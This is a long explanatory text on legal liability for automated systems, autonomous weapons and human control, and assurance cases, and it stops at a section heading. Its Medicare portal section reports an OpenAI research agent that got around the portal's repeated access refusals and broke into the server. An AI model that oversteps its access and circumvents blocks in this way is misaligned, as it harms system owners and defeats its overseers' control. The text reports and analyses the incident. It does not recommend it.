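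- The parties can agree on how to attribute a program's actions. If they haven't, an action belongs to whoever uses the program for that purpose.
- An action still belongs to that person if its outcome was unexpected.
- Countries can add an optional rule under which the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

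A court deciding who the user is might consider who deployed the program, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about each step the program took. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability. If a court attributes a program's order to a manufacturer, for example, other laws then determine what the manufacturer owes. The manufacturer may still have a claim against the company that supplied the software.

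The optional rule would help the manufacturer only if it met both conditions. The first would be hard to meet because an oversized order within the spending limit was foreseeable, especially if the software company had warned about misjudged quantities.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, concerned a much stranger bargain. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, traded there using its own program.

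On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to its pricing program, which could no longer get outside prices. Very few orders were then available on the exchange. Some customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, to trade for bitcoin. Whenever the exchange calculated that a borrower might be unable to repay, it automatically closed the borrower's position at the best available price. On 19 April it closed two customers' positions at an absurd price from B2C2's program, which was the best available.

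Maxime Boonen, who wrote that program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it would have a price to use if the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, and received about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, although its own terms said that a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

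Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken and B2C2 had known it. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. They chose Boonen's because his program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what he had programmed it to do. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The court considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, whereas the trial judge had considered only the time of writing.

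The majority found that Boonen did not have this knowledge. They also held, as the Asia Law Network explains, that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades, and that this kind of mistake could not undo the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for breaking its contract by cancelling them, although it won on a separate claim about trusts. One of the five judges, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental mistake, and he thought such a trader would have.

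Lord Mance's question fits the facts better in one way, since any trader would have seen at once that something was wrong with a price 250 times too high. The majority's approach, however, lets traders rely on completed deals, and here it placed the loss on the company whose oversight had led to the trades. On either approach, the manufacturer would struggle to escape the valve order, because the price was normal and whoever wrote the supplier's program had no reason to think that only a confused customer would order 10,000 valves.

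The majority's test would work badly for a program that learns. Suppose the supplier's program learned by trial and error that some customers' software confuses single valves with boxes, and began sending those customers offers that exploited the confusion. Its programmer might know nothing about this. A court that considered only her knowledge would enforce the orders, even though the supplier was profiting from a mistake that its own system had detected. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this kind of case, in which nobody can readily see how the program reached its decision. UNCITRAL's optional rule might do better, because it depends on what the supplier should have known and does not single out the programmer.

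### Harm to customers and strangers

The cases discussed so far concern contracts, but a machine can also injure people or give them bad information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned bad information. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this.

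Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and described the argument as remarkable. Taken literally, the argument would have failed even if a human employee had given the advice, because employers are generally liable for what employees carelessly tell customers in the course of their work.

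The tribunal held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The decision is a weak precedent. In a message to other academic lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. For example, the tribunal did not explain what reasonable care requires of a company whose chatbot can produce sentences that nobody wrote.

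In July 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, continue on the theory that a software company was the agent of the employers that used its hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, and the company replied that it was not the employer. Judge Rita Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

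The alleged agent is Workday, which can be an agent because it is a company. Its software remains a tool. This could matter a great deal to the purchasing program's maker, because a court may treat a software company as acting for its customers if it takes over a job they used to do. It would not treat the maker of a spreadsheet that way. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. That ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

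California has since legislated against the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause it, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The person suing usually still has to prove that the defendant was careless.

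Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a remote server. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. According to the preamble, manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the resulting harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

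But the directive has large gaps. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. The manufacturer could not use the directive to recover the cost of 9,900 valves, and Moffatt could not have used a similar law either, because he lost only money. The maker of a defective product can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although individual countries may withdraw that defence.

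### Machines without principals

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck argued that rules like these would eventually fail to cover some machines. He accepted that every machine then in use was the instrument of some person or company, which a court could hold responsible. But he expected fully autonomous machines to make decisions based on information they had gathered and analysed themselves, sometimes in circumstances their makers had never considered. Nobody would be directing such a machine, so it would have no principal who could be held responsible.

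Vladeck's main example was the driverless car. He thought ordinary product liability would cope with most crashes, because investigators would usually find a defect. For crashes that nobody can explain, he proposed strict liability, under which the companies that made the car would pay without anyone proving fault or a defect. He argued that the victim had done nothing wrong, that the makers could spread the cost among their customers, and that a predictable rule would avoid years of litigation. He also considered making the car itself a legal person with its own insurance.

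The claim about principals does not fit the rules above very well. On DeMott's account, a program is a tool, so it has a user rather than a principal, and this is true even of a simple program that reorders valves. UNCITRAL attributes a program's actions to its user whether or not anyone directed them, and AB 316 extends to developers and to anyone who modified the system. There can therefore be several possible defendants even when a machine operates entirely unsupervised. The closest case to a machine without a principal is an abandoned program whose owner has been dissolved, though its developer may still be in business.

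Vladeck's unexplained crash is a better objection. Suppose a driverless car swerves into a cyclist, and both the maker and the owner can show that they took every reasonable precaution. AB 316 prevents them from blaming the car, but the cyclist would still lose a negligence claim because nobody was careless. The EU directive might help her by allowing a court to presume a defect, but she would get nothing if the maker rebutted that presumption.

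Whether she should be paid anyway depends on who ought to bear the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Vladeck's answer would treat machines more harshly than people, since a careful human driver who hits a cyclist through bad luck often owes nothing. That could discourage companies from making cars that are safer than human drivers. But if the cars are much safer, such payments will be rare, and the makers can include them in the price.

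### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how these rules apply when a machine goes beyond its instructions but causes little measurable damage. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then, in the early hours of 19 June Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

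The agent got the server to carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent access and the agent had found a way around the blocks. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

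OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing past agent activity. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese made the incident public later that month.

OpenAI accounted for its agent's actions mainly to the Australian government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". Unlike the argument in *Moffatt*, the statement treats the models as OpenAI's own. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. The government also had to account for its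 own response, and in November, at a senator's request, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

These were political and administrative responses, and it is less clear what a court could do. There was no contract, so the rules on automated contracting do not apply. The government could try to sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. If it sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agent had acted autonomously, but the government would still have to prove its loss and a legal basis for recovering it.

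Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the offender intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. If a human researcher at OpenAI had done what the agent did, prosecutors could have charged the researcher and then considered whether the company had authorised or tolerated the conduct. Because an agent did it, there may be nobody to charge. Unless somebody at OpenAI meant the agent to break in, or the company encouraged or tolerated such behaviour, its statement about intention is close to a complete defence. The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

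## Autonomous weapons and human control

Liability rules mostly determine who pays after a machine causes damage. With weapons, governments have also tried to limit in advance what a machine may do by itself. One of their first attempts concerned sea mines.

### The one-hour rule

A contact mine is a floating explosive charge that goes off when a ship hits it. Russia and Japan laid large numbers of them in their war of 1904–5. The mines were very good at sinking warships, but they also sank neutral merchant ships, and some broke loose and drifted down the coast of China among the fishing boats. According to the historian Richard Dunley in *Mines*, the Chinese delegation told the 1907 Hague peace conference that mines had killed between 500 and 600 civilians, although China had been neutral.

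The conference produced the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its first article forbade unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to do so once they missed their target.

The convention regulated the mines' autonomy. A mine works without anyone's involvement once the minelayer sails away, and the convention did not require anyone to watch it. It limited how long a drifting mine could work unattended, but let an anchored mine stay live for months as long as it remained where it had been placed. Neither limit required the mine to tell a battleship from a fishing boat. Similarly, a manufacturer could make its purchasing program stop ordering an hour after the manager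 logged out, but the program could still buy 10,000 valves in that hour.

Britain had wanted to ban mines altogether. According to Dunley, American opposition defeated the proposal, though everyone had expected the objection to come from Germany. The deaths had outraged the American public, but the government decided that such a cheap and flexible weapon was worth keeping.

The compromise had large gaps. It forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy could lay them there by claiming another purpose. Countries at war had to announce the danger zones only when military needs allowed. Countries whose mines didn't yet meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible". And the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it.

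Germany used mines from the start of the war in August 1914, with little regard for neutrals. Within weeks the British Cabinet was discussing how to use them against neutral ships. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called the mine "a hellish device", but by October he was ordering mines laid "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley concludes that moral agreement is not enough to control a weapon that is cheap and works, particularly when each side expects the other to use it. Britain's conduct supports him. Its government had wanted a complete ban but changed its mind within three months of going to war, so better drafting would hardly have restrained it.

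### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often classify weapons by a person's role in the loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. On Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, these are roughly level 5, level 6, and level 7 or above.

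A contact mine has nobody in or on the loop. A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, uses radar to find and track incoming missiles. The crew can set it to wait for their approval before firing, or to fire by itself while they stand ready to stop it. They may need the second setting because a missile flying just above the waves can leave them only seconds to react.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, describes how it works. The Harpy searches for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Whoever launches it does not need to know where any radar is, and nobody has to approve the dive.

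### Three definitions and three weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition but stresses that the user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

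The third definition comes from a United Nations expert group set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Under the definition in the group's December 2025 working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the weapon must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The group argued for two years over the word "identify". The July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), omitted it, and the group later added it, dropped it and restored it.

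| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Excluded by name | Included, as a rudimentary case | Doubtful, because it cannot identify anything |
| Defence gun firing by itself | Included, usually without the special review | Included | Included |
| Defence gun when the crew picks each missile | Semi-autonomous | Not included | Not included |
| Harpy | Included | Included | Included |

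The mine meets the general wording of the American definition, but the directive separately exempts mines. A contact mine probably falls outside the UN wording because it reacts to anything that hits it. A modern mine that detects the engine sound of a particular type of warship would probably count because it identifies its target. Requiring a weapon to "identify" its target therefore tends to exclude the cruder contact mine, which is more dangerous to a passing fishing boat.

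The defence gun shows that a definition can depend on how people use a weapon. The American directive normally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts supervised ones that protect crewed ships from sudden missile attacks. The UN draft covers weapons that only destroy objects, so the gun isn't excluded merely because it shoots at missiles. In September 2026 the group's chair said that a system's capabilities matter, not what its makers designed it for. But the group excluded cases in which the people carrying out an attack have chosen the specific target themselves, so the crew can put the same gun outside the definition by changing a setting.

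The group then had to settle how specific that choice must be. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, gives Norway's examples. An operator who picks out a convoy of enemy tanks on a certain road has chosen a specific group, so the weapon isn't autonomous. An operator who sends a weapon after three known fighters in different parts of the battlefield has not chosen a specific group, because the weapon still has to choose among them. A Harpy's operator chooses only a category, enemy radars, so the Harpy counts as autonomous.

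Some countries wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator had also set the time of the attack. China objected that the exclusion would then no longer cover many weapons that are not autonomous. It said that weapons triggered by something other than the operator had existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know in advance when they will go off. Mines fit this description, though China did not mention them.

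### Present but not in control

A person's place in the loop doesn't show how much that person understands. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries twice shot down allied aircraft. The Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and software to track and classify objects in the air, and can destroy them with missiles.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its two-man crew. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery could not check with its headquarters because it had no link to them. According to the British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed the classification and fired, so the humans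 in the loop contributed only their agreement with the software. The board found that the software's criteria for such missiles were much too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and that the battery crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recounts that the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready. The people on the loop had the power to stop the launch but did not realise that readying the launchers had permitted it.

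The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that its designers had expected. In Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even rare misclassifications were likely to kill somebody. Bainbridge's point that people cannot check a machine's reasoning in real time applies especially to these crews, because they might have died if they had waited to be sure.

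### Two conditions for control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what was missing in such cases. They took Fischer and Ravizza's account, in which control depends on responding to reasons, and extended it to machines and the people around them. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. One can test this by asking whether the system would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Their second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for those actions.

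The Patriot failed the first condition in the Tornado case. The coalition wanted to destroy missiles and spare its own aircraft, but the software gave both the same label. The second condition was probably not met either. The crew fired, but did not understand how readily the software would mistake a plane for a missile. Its designers may have understood that, but they did not decide how to use it in Kuwait.

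The captain who lays a contact mine, by contrast, may know exactly what it does and accept responsibility for it, which satisfies tracing. But the mine does not satisfy tracking, because it explodes in the same way whether the ship is an enemy cruiser or a neutral ferry, whatever the reasons for sparing the ferry, so understanding a weapon is not enough to control it.

These conditions do not require anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. A well-designed machine in a suitable place might meet both without human supervision. The Patriot probably met neither, even though a crew was at the controls. This account of control seems right, but it won't satisfy people who think a human should make each decision to kill. It is also hard to turn into a legal rule, because tracking comes in degrees and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure for how much is enough.

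The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise judgement before launch and leave the rest to the weapon, and what is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the setting. An officer who studied the area carefully before launching a Harpy might meet this requirement. However, the directive also requires a weapon to keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or get more instructions. This is close to the tracking condition and resembles the one-hour rule, except that the commander sets the time limit.

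The standard appears not to have changed in 2026. A working paper by Sari (2026) still cites the January 2023 version, though this does not prove that the text was still in force. US policy around the standard did change. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January 2026 with a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that by September a senior diplomat was saying the US position in the UN talks had hardened over the previous six months.

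The UN group's December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, including by learning, and that people can switch it off in time or it disables itself. Self-disabling was also the idea in 1907, but the draft sets no fixed time limit and uses "should" instead of a prohibition.

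### When somebody has to judge the target

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military one. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object in view is of that type. An officer can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still confirm that the object the sensor has found is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. When a weapon selects its own targets, that confirmation is left to the weapon.

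The Red Cross holds that machines may do technical work but people must make the legal judgements. Because nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, its users must determine beforehand that every strike it could make, anywhere and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. The Red Cross therefore wants strict limits on where and for how long these weapons operate.

In his Lieber Institute article, Sari objects that there is no particular target to verify when the weapon is activated. He argues that if people had to complete every legal judgement by then, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which is not what the Red Cross believes. The Red Cross could answer that tight enough limits make it safe to delegate the later check to the weapon. If the only radars in a stretch of sea belong to enemy warships, any match the Harpy finds there will be a lawful target. This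 answer is good for radars at sea but poor for people in a town, where a fighter may surrender or a civilian may pick up a rifle after launch.

Sari thinks designers have three options. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, but current systems are widely thought to be incapable of weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot handle, such as possible damage to a civilian building. A weapon of this kind would be easier to build but much less useful.

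### Prohibition, regulation or existing law

People who want autonomous weapons prohibited argue partly from dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have no morality and cannot die. A soldier can at least recognise that he is killing a person and hold back, whereas a machine that targets by heat and shape only matches a body to a stored profile. One objection is that an artillery shell recognises nothing either, but somebody aimed the shell at something in particular. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody who decided to attack the person who died. Sparrow's demand that someone be answerable for such deaths also supports a prohibition.

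Their other argument is that these weapons are unpredictable. The Red Cross contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is predictable. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot aim it lawfully. The UN human rights office adds that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states ban them. The dignity argument applies only to attacks on people, not to a gun that shoots down missiles. Most campaigners accept this. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. The Red Cross takes much the same position.

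The case for regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them is strongest where a weapon protects people at little risk to bystanders. Banning the ship's gun would endanger its crew with no obvious benefit to anyone else, and no navy would agree to it. Rules that limit targets, places and times can allow the gun at sea but restrict the same technology on a city street. They would also settle questions that experts in existing law still dispute, such as whether a machine may complete the check on a target. Austria argued in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself and so weaken it. The main practical difficulty is verification, because a software update could let a weapon fire without waiting for approval, and an inspector might see no difference from the outside.

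The United States, Russia, India and Turkey hold that existing law is enough. Their best argument is that the laws of war already apply to every weapon and place their duties on people, so no commander can excuse a massacre by blaming a machine. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is already unlawful. General rules may also last longer than technical ones. Sari warns that formulas based on today's division of labour between people and machines will soon be out of date. Some autonomous weapons might also spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine need not shoot first to protect itself, so it could hold fire until its target was confirmed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, records Russia saying that such weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should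 decide what form human control takes.

That last point is also the position's weakness, because if each state decides what control means, two armies can claim to obey the same law while one has a person approve every strike and the other lets its weapons strike without approval. The treaties also don't bind every state equally. Turkey reminded the group in September that it had never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that spells out the duty to verify targets. The United States, India and Israel have not joined it either. Existing law may be enough in principle, but its supporters would have to agree on what it requires of a state using a Harpy before anyone could tell whether they were following it.

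### The decision of 21 November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Austria said that a few delegations had forced late changes, some of them fundamental, and the deletion of important paragraphs. Turkey accepted the text only on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day. The report left open whether its contents should become law, a decision for the convention's 128 member states, which met in Geneva in November for their Seventh Review Conference.

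Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, says that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one opponent was enough to block the proposal. The previous review conference had ended in much the same way in December 2021. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that states agreed only to keep talking.

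UN talks on autonomous weapons ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 the group is due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The word "elaborate" was a compromise, because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

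Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The result fell well short of the binding treaty that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, as Anews reported, and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee in October. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

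The mandate is an advance on 2021 because the group now has an instrument to draft and a deadline for recommending its legal status. But it does not oblige the countries that objected in November to accept a binding protocol in 2028, and they can still block one.

Supporters of a treaty could bypass them by negotiating through the General Assembly, where a majority can open talks. Countries frustrated with this convention went outside it to negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up its mines.

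## What assurance is and how it is argued

An inspector may be unable to tell from the outside whether an autonomous weapon will wait for a person's approval. A manufacturer has the same difficulty with its purchasing program. Most people who depend on complicated machines cannot look inside them, so they need good grounds for believing what others tell them about these machines.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint standard from three international engineering bodies, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". On this definition assurance consists of evidence and reasoning, so a manager's feeling of confidence is not enough. The standard requires a claim to be true or false and to specify which property it concerns, within what limits, under what conditions and for how long. "The purchasing program is reliable"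 does not qualify. A better claim would be that for the next six months, with the present suppliers, fewer than one order in 1,000 will be for more than twice the quantity the storeroom needs.

Four other words are easy to confuse with assurance. Verification checks a machine against its specification, and validation checks it against what its users need. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, describes these as building the thing right and building the right thing. The purchasing program would pass verification against its $5,000 limit but fail validation, because the storeroom needed only 100 valves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that engineers can in principle verify a system with perfect accuracy, but that validation depends on assumptions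 about the system's surroundings, which they consider among the most error-prone parts of the job.

Certification is a decision by an authority, such as an aviation regulator, that a machine meets a required standard. A certificate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and the steamboat inspectors of 1838 could issue one with hardly any evidence. Trust is an attitude that people can have with or without good grounds, and the Patriot crews in Iraq trusted their software without good grounds.

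### The safety case

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. At the time, British rules mostly specified what equipment operators had to have, and inspectors checked that they had it. In 1990 Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator be required to submit a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards on its own platform and brought them under control.

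Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster. Its nuclear and chemical industries already used them, and they later spread to railways, military equipment and eventually driverless cars. AI developers have now begun to borrow the idea. A fixed test had suited boilers, but an oil platform can go wrong in more ways than general rules could cover. Its operator knows it best, but also has the most to gain from concluding that it is safe.

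A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), an assurance case includes claims, evidence, arguments and context. The argument usually splits the main claim into smaller ones until each is simple enough to support directly with evidence. The context defines where the argument applies.

For the purchasing program, the main claim could be the one about bad orders, meaning orders for more than twice the quantity needed. The context would be the current version of the program, the current suppliers and the next six months. The argument might be that an order can be too large only if the program has the wrong stock figure, misreads the unit of sale or miscalculates, which leaves three smaller claims to support.

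| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The stock figures are right | Staff count a sample of bins by hand every week |
| The program reads the unit of sale correctly | A buyer compares its reading of each catalogue entry with the actual packaging |
| The program calculates the right quantity | A long run of test orders contains no bad one |

The evidence seems sound, but the three smaller claims don't prove the main one. The program could place a correct order for 100 valves, fail to record it, and then order another 100 that the storeroom doesn't need. All three claims could be true while the program kept ordering too many valves, so somebody has to check the reasoning as carefully as the evidence.

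The 2025 standard requires the argument in an assurance case to be sound, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. This is surprisingly strict. Taken literally, it means that a document with even one false premise is not an assurance case, and its readers may have no way to know. In practice, the manufacturer can find out only whether it has good reasons to accept each premise.

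### How many clean orders are enough

How long should the run of test orders be? Suppose that each order has the same probability *p* of being bad and that the orders are independent, so that one going wrong makes no difference to the next. The chance of *n* good orders in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The manufacturer wants a run so long that a program with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through it. That requires

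*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For one bad order in 1,000, *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 2,995. At 20 orders a working day, that would take about seven months. When *p* is small the answer is close to 3/*p*, so showing that a program is ten times better takes ten times as many orders.

Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The chance that the program is that good need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the manufacturer knew about the program before the test. One bad order during the test raises the requirement to about 4,740. For the case in the table, 2,995 clean orders are not enough, because they allow for miscalculation at a rate of up to one in 1,000, which is the whole allowance, and wrong stock figures and misread units must fit within it too. Dividing the allowance equally among the three would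 mean about 9,000 clean test orders for the calculation alone.

These numbers are manageable for valves but not for aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 about flight-control software, for which the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the target to regulators, who require such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which can be up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. By the formula, a test would have to run without a failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies of the software day and night would reduce that to 340 years.

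Regulators certify airliners, and the safety record suggests they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers understand conventional flight software almost completely and can give reasons to think it contains no dangerous faults. If they are 95 percent sure of this, testing only has to address the remaining 5 percent of doubt. *n* hours without a failure then make another 10*n* likely, whereas without such knowledge they would give only about an even chance of another *n*.

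The regulator can also build confidence year by year instead of needing a lifetime's worth on the first day. A new type has only a few aircraft in its first year, and they might fly 100,000 hours in total. On Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year, and one machine could complete them in 14 months. The first year's flying then provides evidence for the second, when there are more aircraft. The weak point is the 95 percent, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the engineers' reasons for it are poor, the test hours justify much less confidence than they seem to.

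### Driverless miles

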